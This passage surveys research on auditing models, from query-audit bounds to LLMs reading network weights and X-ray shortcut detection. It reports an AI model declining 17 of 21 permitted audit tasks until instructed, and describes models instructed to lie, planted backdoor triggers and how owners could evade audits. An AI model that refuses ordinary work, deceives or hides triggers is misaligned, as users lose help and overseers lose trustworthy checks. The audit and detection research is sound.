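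A restricted class leaves the owner fewer models that fit the audit answers. Once 19 queries have revealed an 18-item additive score, no other score in the class fits the answers, so the diameter is zero. Godinot and colleagues also cite a bound from Yan and Zhang, who introduced this kind of audit. Under that bound, the number of random queries needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the class. The natural logarithm is about 37 for scores with 18 items, each worth a whole number of points from zero to seven, and a fixed cut-off, but about 182,000 for all yes-or-no functions of the same items, which is nearly 5,000 times as large.

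To show what happens between these extremes, the paper uses a toy model that stores the answers for a limited number of applicants and rejects everyone else. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 300 in one group and 700 in the other, and the auditor's queries produce only rejections. If the model can store 50 answers, the owner could later approve 50 applicants in either group, so the diameter is 50/300 + 50/700, or about 0.24. If it can store 800 answers and the auditor queries 10% of each group, the diameter is 1.8, the same as for a class with no restrictions. In simulations with 100 queries, even the best possible choice of queries was no better than a random one once the model could store more than about 70% of the applicants.

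Few real models can fit every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues therefore extend the result to models that can fit any answers on the audited cases and still predict well elsewhere, as some very large models can. They conclude that random sampling is the best strategy for these models too. This argument is weaker because they prove only a lower bound on the diameter, which limits what any strategy can achieve but doesn't show that random sampling does as well as the best one.

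### Tests on real classes of model

The researchers also tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, covering 395 students, 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data and the incomes of 22,268 people. They treated each of the 500 settings they tried, such as different tree depths, as a separate class. They measured each class's capacity by how well it fitted random labels, then estimated the diameter after a random audit of 10% of the data.

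The diameter rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income data it reached almost 2 for the most flexible classes, so auditing a tenth of the cases guaranteed almost nothing about the model the owner might use next. On the COMPAS data no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was smaller. This may be because many defendants have identical inputs, so any model must treat them alike.

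This is the most direct formal evidence that built-in structure makes a model easier to audit, but the structure has to limit the model's capacity. A single decision tree is transparent, yet trees with loose size limits reached the maximum diameter. An owner who declares "a tree with at most four leaves" therefore helps the auditor much more than one who declares only "a tree".

An honest owner's model would usually be easy to audit. On the income and COMPAS data, the settings that predicted best had low capacity and a diameter near zero. But a dishonest owner could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy in most cases. This matters little for linear models, whose least auditable settings still had low capacity on the two larger datasets. It is more worrying for boosted trees, which covered almost the whole range of capacity on the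 student and income data.

The theorem also shows how secrecy limits an audit. If the owner won't reveal even the model's class, the auditor has to allow for every possible function. The auditor can then guarantee no more about an undisclosed formula with two inputs than about a huge network, though publishing one sentence about the formula's form would change that.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than query access, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because an owner could also swap the model after an auditor had read its weights. The auditor needs to confirm that the model in use is the one that was audited. Godinot and colleagues suggest certificates, which are proofs that the owner produces and the auditor can check with little computation. Repeat visits would also help. The theorem covers only one round of queries, but an auditor who returns unannounced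 with 4,802 new random cases per group can measure the gap in the model then in use.

### Trading access for data and compute

Auditors often have to negotiate for access. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe this case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and ask what an auditor gains from more access, compared with more queries or computing power.

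They automate the auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, to answer an audit question from whatever the auditor can obtain. They test the probe on cases where they know the answer, and vary three resources: access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of parameters in the probe). At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels add the model's raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate computations), starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times and drew lines through the combinations that worked equally well, which show how much of one resource can replace another.

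| | Estimating a group gap | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small networks | 1,500 small networks | Four language models |
| Access beyond the output | Raw score, three hidden layers | Raw score, three hidden layers | Word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
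| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The plotted results are somewhat optimistic because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases. A real auditor would not know which run was best.

**Group gaps.** Each small network makes a yes-or-no decision from five inputs, including group membership, and the probe estimates the difference in the rate of "yes" between groups. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits the sampling arithmetic, since the gap can be calculated from the decisions alone. Query access also did as well as weight access in tests on small clinical networks.

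The benefit of compute probably wouldn't carry over to an ordinary audit. The probe had to learn from examples how to calculate the gap from a batch of queries and answers, but an auditor can just subtract one average from the other. Some of the smallest probes also had only one unit in each layer when they received 100 queries.

**Swapped answers.** Here the owner sometimes replies to a query with the model's answer to a different input. To make the swaps hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input for which the model was about equally confident of the opposite decision. A probe that received only the decision had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it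 retains details that later layers discard. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

An auditor can't tell from a single "yes" which application produced it without knowing what the model should have answered. The probe never had that information, and its average AUROC was only about 0.69 even with access to every hidden layer. An auditor with the deployed model's weights could run the query and compare the results, which would expose every swap that changed the decision. The study doesn't test this because it only had access to the hidden layers. Knowing the model's structure could also give the auditor something to check the answers against. If the owner has declared an additive score and returns exact points, a few extra queries will show whether the answers are consistent with any such score.

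The third task is to detect lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

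From the text alone, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, with the other two in between. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for the lack of access to hidden layers. With 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, the probes reached 0.90, nearly as good as the 0.92 they reached with 100 replies and one hidden layer. With 3,000 replies and one layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 replies. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could replace the hidden layers entirely.

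This does not mean that a developer can offer auditors one layer and keep the rest private, because the probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie. In one, a model denies knowing something after the user reveals a harmful purpose. In another, it chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In a third, it claims the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

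More training data or more access to the model sometimes made this worse. For probes that read the model's hidden layers, more training data lowered the average AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. On the changed answers, the probes did best when they used word probabilities without hidden layers. This is probably because the hidden layers carry traces of the instruction to deceive, so the probes learned to detect that instruction as well as the lie. Llama's scores dropped least on the kind of lie whose hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie, which supports this explanation.

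An auditor of a deployed language model rarely knows what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to how well such a probe would work. Examples of several kinds of lie would probably improve the probe more than further examples of one kind or access to more layers.

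## Auditing small neural networks from their weights

A neural network's weights determine every prediction it makes, so in principle they give an auditor all the information needed, but they come as a long list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have recently tried having language models audit networks from these numbers, and two experiments from November 2026 used planted flaws to measure how well this works.

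### Can a language model read weights?

Both experiments responded to *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by MIT PhD student Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues. They reported that GPT-6 Astra had recognised a network trained to play Pong from its weights alone, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes. Astra also repaired a simulated car's steering network by changing 3.5% of the network's weights. It failed a harder test, identifying from the weights alone which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model the researchers had trained to agree with users.

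Critics replied within days that the post had mixed two abilities. Matthew Honnibal pointed out that Astra worked from raw weights alone in only three experiments, and could run Python in every experiment on language models. Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn a game network's first layer into a heat map of the board, where a person can easily spot Pac-Man's maze.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) confirmed the basic result. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games that Astra hadn't seen in the original tests. From the Whac-A-Mole network, Astra recovered the nine holes where moles appear, but it wrongly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, and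 it missed the whack action. It generally recovered where things were on the board, but not how the game worked.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Opus on image networks of about 125,000 weights. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten categories, four vehicles and six animals. Ahmed renumbered the network's outputs, which doesn't change how it works. Opus still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them by the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it mislabeled automobile and truck as deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of category pairs were wrong. An auditor should therefore put little trust in a correct description of a well-known kind of network, because the language model may have supplied the meaning from memory.

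How a network got its weights may matter more for auditing than its size. Astra can also write weights from a plan. It wrote a network that plays Breakout well with only 815 of its 20,486 weights different from zero, while a trained network of the same shape uses nearly all its weights. Goworek and colleagues had Opus and Astra translate Astra's network into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both showed that the network ignores the bricks. The result fits the hypothesis that built-in structure helps an auditor, although the team didn't report trying the same translation on a trained network.

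### Radiotherapy networks with four written rules

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave the language model a written account of what each network should do. Their networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. A request sets a dose for the tumour region and limits for nearby organs, measured in grays (Gy). It goes to an automated planner unless it meets one of four conditions, in which case the network should escalate it to a physicist:

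1. The dose wanted throughout the tumour region is higher than the maximum allowed at any point in it (the cap rule).
2. So much of the jaw lies inside the tumour region that no plan can respect the jaw's own limit (the jaw rule).
3. The limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows (the cord rule).
4. The request names a structure that nobody has outlined for this patient (the missing-structure rule).

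The jaw rule needs some arithmetic. At most 5% of the tumour region may get less than the dose goal, which is 10 cc if the region measures 200 cc. If the region contains 17.8 cc of jaw, at least 7.8 cc of jaw must get the full dose. The request is impossible if the goal is 66.5 Gy and the jaw limit is 53.1 Gy.

Each of the main networks has eight inputs and two layers of 16 units, with 144 parameters in the first layer, 272 in the second and 17 in the output, for a total of 433. The networks learned human-written rules from examples, and the researchers planted flaws by altering those examples. To hide the jaw rule, for instance, they made sure that every training request that broke it also broke the cap rule, so the network could get every training case right without using the jaw rule. Other networks learned a cord threshold that was 3 Gy too lenient, or a hidden trigger that sent requests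 with a missing structure to the planner whenever the tumour region measured between 212 and 216 cc.

Opus received the rules and the weights of one network at a time, with no data and no way to run code. In a separate test, it could send a network up to 150 requests but couldn't see the weights.

| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found from queries | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
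| One of the four rules hidden | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, and it needed the weights to do so. When asked for a best guess without them, it picked the jaw rule all three times and predicted the opposite mistake, a network that escalates too many requests.

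### How a flaw shows in the weights

A network that doesn't follow a rule makes little use of that rule's inputs, so its first-layer weights on them stay small. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the size of these weights for each rule, and the hidden rule had the smallest average every time.

The shifted threshold takes slightly more work. The network receives each dose as (Gy − 50)/10. Take a first-layer unit that compares the lowest cord dose the anatomy allows (the floor) with the requested limit, using weights of w and −w and a bias of b. Its sum is

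w × (floor − limit)/10 + b

and the unit switches on when this is above zero, which happens when the floor exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w. If w is 2 and b is −0.5, that is 2.5 Gy. In the flawed networks the earliest cord unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy, while in every other network that had such a unit it switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. Opus found the shift by doing this calculation.

The researchers chose both statistics after they knew which flaws to look for, whereas Opus had to decide what to check. Being able to do so is useful in an audit, where nobody supplies a list of possible flaws. But every hidden rule and shifted threshold was visible in single units, so the experiment doesn't show that Opus can follow a computation spread across many units. Opus also found and repaired the hidden jaw rule in four larger networks, of 1,377 and 4,801 parameters, but the averages identified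 that rule too.

Opus repaired all 16 flaws it found, changing a median of three parameters. The threshold repairs changed only biases. In 14 of the 16 cases, the repair made no correct decision wrong in about 420,000 test requests. The conventional repair, further training on correctly labelled requests, took seconds and fixed all 18 networks, but changed nearly every parameter. A physicist can read an edit of three numbers, which is an advantage when somebody has to approve it.

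Some of the edits were still dangerous because they used weights of 100,000 or more. Computers often run networks in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. In that format, most of these repaired networks produced an undefined score. An undefined score does not count as above zero, so every request went to the automated planner, including those that needed a physicist. Repairs need to be tested with the arithmetic the clinic will use. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading and editing weights, likewise concludes that language models lack the precision to patch networks without unintended damage.

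### Clearing a healthy network

Opus did much worse on networks with no flaws. Of five such networks, it cleared two without being told to answer at once. It cleared a third only after the researchers told it to do so, and it called that verdict tentative. After the same instruction on the fourth, it reported a flaw that didn't exist, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

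The interface's safety filter explains some of this, since it interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks but only one of 23 audits of hidden rules, shifted thresholds and larger networks. More time also helped. One clearance took 38 minutes and about 275,000 tokens, more than any audit in the first round could use.

Finding a fault is easier than certifying that there is none, because a single wrongly handled request proves that a network is faulty, while clearing the network requires covering every possible request. The auditor can also use a weak set of weights to decide where to look for a fault. Finding one fault doesn't rule out others. In an earlier round, four networks with a hidden jaw rule also sent the planner about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. The researchers hadn't intended this second flaw, and Opus reported only the jaw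 rule.

### Testing against the protocol

Because the four rules are exact, the researchers could write them as a few lines of code, label any number of invented requests and compare the answers with each network's. They ran all 21 networks on 399,528 requests in 0.4 seconds. Networks with a hidden rule or shifted threshold made at least 10,523 errors each, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the three healthy ones made zero to three. The error counts separated every flawed network from every healthy one without anyone having to interpret the weights.

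These learned models could be checked, whatever their internal structure, because there was a written specification to check them against. This seriously qualifies the hypothesis, though it depends on people having fixed the specification in advance. The model's form need not show any trace of that specification.

The 399,528 requests lay outside the trigger's window, so the trigger networks' errors showed that something was wrong with them, but not that they had a trigger. Random queries can easily miss a trigger this narrow. Suppose an auditor draws requests at random over the allowed ranges. Tumour volumes run from 80 to 400 cc, so the 4 cc window covers 4/320, or 1.25%, of them. A structure is missing in 20% of requests, which leaves 0.25% that meet both conditions. The chance that 150 random queries include at least one is

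1 − 0.9975^150 = 0.31

or 31%. The auditor would need about 1,200 queries for a 95% chance. Even a hit may reveal nothing, because a request that breaks another rule could go to the physicist anyway. Only about 31% of random requests are free of the other three problems, and counting just those hits brings the chance down to roughly 11%. Among 400,000 random requests, however, about 1,000 should fall in the window, so an auditor who can run that many and check each one against the protocol would almost certainly catch the trigger.

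Well-chosen queries work far better than random ones. If the auditor reports a missing structure in every request, leaves everything else in order and raises the tumour volume 4 cc at a time, at least one of 81 queries is certain to fall inside the window. But this works only if the auditor already suspects a trigger based on volume. In the query test, Opus found the trigger in one of three networks, and the window it described was 4.5 times too wide.

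### Proving that a network follows its rules

In formal verification, an auditor writes the specification as exact conditions, and instead of testing sample inputs, a program either proves that no input breaks the conditions or finds one that does. These networks suit the method because each unit is either off and contributes zero, or on and contributes a weighted sum. Once the program fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check over a range of inputs.

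A cord check with a single unit shows the idea. Let d be the amount by which the floor exceeds the limit, and let the network compute

h = max(0, d − 2.6)
score = 10h − 1

with a score above zero meaning "escalate". The rule requires this for every d of at least 0.3, since the study ignores differences smaller than that. There are two cases. While the unit is off, d is at most 2.6 and the score is −1, so the program can return d = 1 as a request the network gets wrong. Now replace 2.6 with zero. The unit is on for every d of at least 0.3, the score is 10d − 1, and its lowest value is 2. That proves the repaired check for every such request, including those nobody would have thought to test.

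A network with 32 such units has up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off. Verifiers avoid checking every combination by showing that whole groups are impossible or harmless, but the work grows quickly with network size. Nusrat and Nusrat didn't run a verifier, but they expect one would have beaten Opus on networks this small. They are probably right, since all four rules are simple comparisons between sums of inputs.

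For large networks, no method is known to be both complete and fast. A post on the forum LessWrong, *naturally learned behaviors in deep mlps resist detection*, notes that finding the input that maximises a network's output is NP-hard in general. It also suggests that ordinarily trained networks may be easier to search than the worst case, because nobody designed their weights to resist the search.

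Someone who plants a trigger on purpose may well design it to be as hard to find as possible. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that uses digital signatures, which are codes that let a computer check who sent a message. The attacker adds a part to the model that changes the output only when the input carries a valid signature. Nobody can efficiently produce such an input without the attacker's secret key, so no practical number of queries will find a case where the altered model differs from the original. An auditor who saw the weights might still notice the added part, but the same researchers proved that for certain kinds of model, even an auditor with all the weights can't efficiently tell a model with a trigger from a clean one.

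Both proofs rest on standard assumptions about which problems computers can't solve efficiently. They have little bearing on a network of 433 parameters, which is far too small to check a signature and can be verified completely. For bigger models, they imply that a clean audit of the weights can't rule out a hidden trigger, so an auditor worried about sabotage also has to find out who trained the model and on what data.

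### Stroke networks without a written rule

Most clinical networks have no protocol to test against. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, studied this situation using networks that predict death within a month of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke caused by bleeding around the brain. They simulated 20,000 patients for each dataset, so they knew the true relationships in the data. Some inputs were invented laboratory values, so the language model could not guess their effects from medical knowledge.

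The researchers planted a threshold in some networks, where one laboratory value, on a scale from 0 to 10, had no effect up to 6 and raised the log-odds of death by 0.9 per unit above that. In others they planted an interaction, where risk was higher only when two values were both high. Astra had to describe each network and write a simpler model that imitated it. To score the threshold, the researchers compared the effect of moving the value from 5 to 9 with the effect of moving it from 1 to 5. In the formula that generated the data, these effects are 2.7 and 0, so the difference is 2.7. They counted the relationship as recovered if Astra's simpler model showed a difference in the right direction that was at least half as large as the network's own.

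The table combines both relationships, including weaker versions in the smallest network.

| Weights in the network | Recovered without tools | Recovered with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| 2,817 | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 12 of 12 |

Without tools, Astra's answers became unreliable when the network had 3,457 weights. Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated how the prediction changes around one average patient and assumed the same slopes everywhere. The slopes were correct near that patient, but a model with constant slopes can't show a threshold, because raising an input from 5 to 9 always has the same effect as raising it from 1 to 5.

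With the calculator, which let it run numerical code on the network, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs. In 12 of those runs it could obtain only the network's predictions, and it did as well as when it had the weights. In 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship, it never falsely reported one.

A network's weights are only one of many ways to write down the same function. Liu and Yang's smallest networks have eight hidden units. Reordering the units doesn't change a network's predictions, and neither does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of any one unit. This gives 8! × 2^8, or more than 10 million, different lists of weights that make identical predictions. With a calculator and queries, Astra could study the function directly.

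In the radiotherapy study, Opus found every hidden rule and shifted threshold it was tested on from queries, in two to three minutes per network, and it found as many triggers from queries as from the weights. These results don't support Liu and Yang's claim that query access did worse than weight reading in that study, so the two studies agree better than Liu and Yang suggest.

A drawback of faithful reading was that Astra also reported small effects that training had produced by accident. In the networks with no planted relationship, it still listed three to eight unexpected effects per run, all of them real features of the networks. Refitting doesn't always expose such accidents. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients all learned the same interaction, which wasn't in the formula behind the data. An auditor who trusts any pattern that appears in every resample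 would have accepted it.

### Finding a biased label

Liu and Yang also deliberately introduced an error into the training labels. In some places, families take dying patients home, and the hospital may never record the death. To imitate this, they lowered the recorded risk of women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, and trained a network of 209 weights on the altered labels. Its log-odds for these women were 1.6 lower than those of a network trained on correct labels, so a woman with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 12%.

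Astra had to find any group whose predicted risk didn't match its other characteristics. Under a one-sentence general instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. In the audits, it argued that nobody could call a group's risk too low without a reference to compare it with. Astra was logically right, and this is the same problem of a missing standard that came up earlier. When the researchers told it to choose a sensible reference, say which one and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks.

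With a calculator, the auditor found the affected group in all six runs and located the age boundary almost exactly. In three of those runs, it had only query access to the network. It generated a balanced population of imaginary patients, fitted an additive model to the network's predictions for them, and searched for groups where the predictions departed from that model. In six runs on the network trained with correct labels, it raised one false alarm. Without tools, it found the group in two of three runs, both times placing the boundary at 70.

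Two scripts followed the same plan without a language model. One searched the departures with a small decision tree and failed. The other tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no characteristics, with an optional age limit, and reported women farmers over 70 in less than a second. Its group overlapped the true one by 53% (patients in both groups divided by patients in either), so it left out nearly half of the affected women. The researchers designed this search knowing what sort of group they had planted. Astra designed its own search, which is more useful than a script's speed to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

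Repair went less well. The researchers told Astra which patients were in the group and asked it to raise their log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. No smooth network can make such a sharp change at age 65. When no tolerance was stated, Astra minimised the largest error for any one patient by adding 0.8 to everyone's log-odds. With a calculator and a stated tolerance, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 and shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script that turned one hidden unit into a detector for the group did slightly better.

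This method finds bias only when the bias is an interaction. If hospitals had missed deaths among all farmers, regardless of age or sex, the additive model would have learned a lower risk for farmers and the network would have matched it, so neither Astra nor the scripts would have had anything to report. To find such a bias, the auditor would have to trace what happened to the patients who went home, because this network, unlike the radiotherapy networks, came with no rule that gives the right answer for each patient.

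## Auditing image networks and networks built on named concepts

The stroke networks had named inputs, such as age, so an auditor could change one and describe the effect in clinical terms. An image network's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel has a fixed clinical meaning, as in the earlier mole example. The network's early weights belong to small filters that slide across the whole image and respond to edges or textures, which appear in images of both healthy and diseased chests. DenseNet-121, a standard image network, has about seven million parameters, and an auditor can't tell from any one of them whether the network relies on the lungs.

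### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The model's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Radiology reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, since a second network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from both places. On images from one hospital at a time, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its performance in Indiana was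 therefore about normal, and the 0.931 was inflated.

To test whether networks use such differences, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
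| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it did on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had the higher pneumonia rate.

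Heatmaps showed that one clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency patients from inpatients every time. The emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

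Early COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on two such datasets. The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. A logistic regression on 1,024 features extracted by a network had the same problem, so simplifying the final step didn't help.

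### Testing at other hospitals

An auditor should start by testing the network at outside hospitals, because this can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. The test should cover the network's alert thresholds as well as its AUROC. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121 on NIH images and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford it was still fairly good at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema) above those without it (AUROC 0.83). But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, it detected only 0.8% of the oedema cases at Stanford (one patient in 121), compared with 42.4% at the NIH.

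A good result at another hospital is weaker evidence. Across ten findings, the network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Some shortcuts also work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a network that detects drains could score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets, so even 0.70 may overstate how well their network recognised the disease.

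Auditors can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether image sharpness or contrast alone separates positive from negative cases. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Editing the suspected cue

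Once an auditor suspects that a network relies on a cue, the most direct test is to change the cue and leave the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. In the COVID-negative image, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted chance from about one in a million to 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

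They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. This raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77, far more than most random patches did, but the predicted chance stayed below 1%. An auditor should therefore report both whether a cue's effect is statistically significant and whether it can change the diagnosis. These examples involve only a few images, and an audit would need to repeat the tests on hundreds.

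Adding a disease to an image is harder than moving a marker, and *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to do it. The generator added one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays, and four existing networks were then run on the edited images. All four changed their predictions for findings other than the one requested. In Ark+, the least affected network, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

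The paper attributes these changes to shortcuts, but some were probably correct responses to the image. Radiologists who checked the edited X-rays saw an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to show oedema and, for most other findings, in 35–50%. An auditor who uses such a generator needs radiologists to check its output. Running some images through the generator without adding a finding would also help, by showing how much the editing alone changes the predictions.

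Edited images can also be used to repair a network. When the team trained a network on both real and edited X-rays, its AUROC on outside data improved for five of six findings. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the network learned to underestimate a disease when another was present.

### Comparing subgroups

If editing isn't practical, an auditor can compare a network's performance on real patients with and without the cue. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier study in which a network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on those without. They tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both images and medical text, and got 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

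The smaller gap is encouraging, but a comparison within subgroups can hide this shortcut. If every image in a group contains a drain, detecting drains doesn't help rank the images in that group. The shortcut raises the AUROC when patients with drains are compared with patients without them, so an auditor should also check whether the AUROC for all patients together is much higher than in either group. MedCLIP's overall AUROC was 0.839, which suggests that drains contributed little to it.

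This conclusion depends on knowing who had a drain. People had checked the drain labels for images with pneumothorax, but another network had labelled the rest. According to its labels, 46% of test images without pneumothorax contained a chest drain, which seems far too high. The researchers also looked closely at five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

### How saliency maps work

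A saliency map colours an image to show which areas affected the prediction most. The simplest version measures how much the output would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter, and repeats this for every pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the network's last image layer, which in Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet is a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell contributes to the score for a disease, which is the average contribution plus a constant. If four cells contributed 9, 2, 1 and 0, the average would be 3, and the map would colour the first cell most strongly.

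The map therefore shows which part of the image the network used, but not what it responded to there. If a drain lies across a diseased lung, the map highlights the same area whether the network responded to the drain or to the disease.

Some maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks that had memorised shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still outlined the object when the weights were random, much as an edge-detection filter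 would.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the sanity check depend on the images and the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. An auditor should therefore run the check on the network and images under audit. Passing is a minimal requirement, since it shows only that the map depends on what the network learned.

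### Can maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted flaws. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category, for instance hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as flawed if making the same change to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

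They scored how similar two maps looked, with 1 meaning identical. For gradient maps of the hand X-rays, three comparisons matter:

- When the tag was in the image, the flawed network's map had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.
- The *sound* network's map of the same images scored 0.56 against that ideal map, although this network didn't use the tag.
- When the tag was absent, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.37 to each other.

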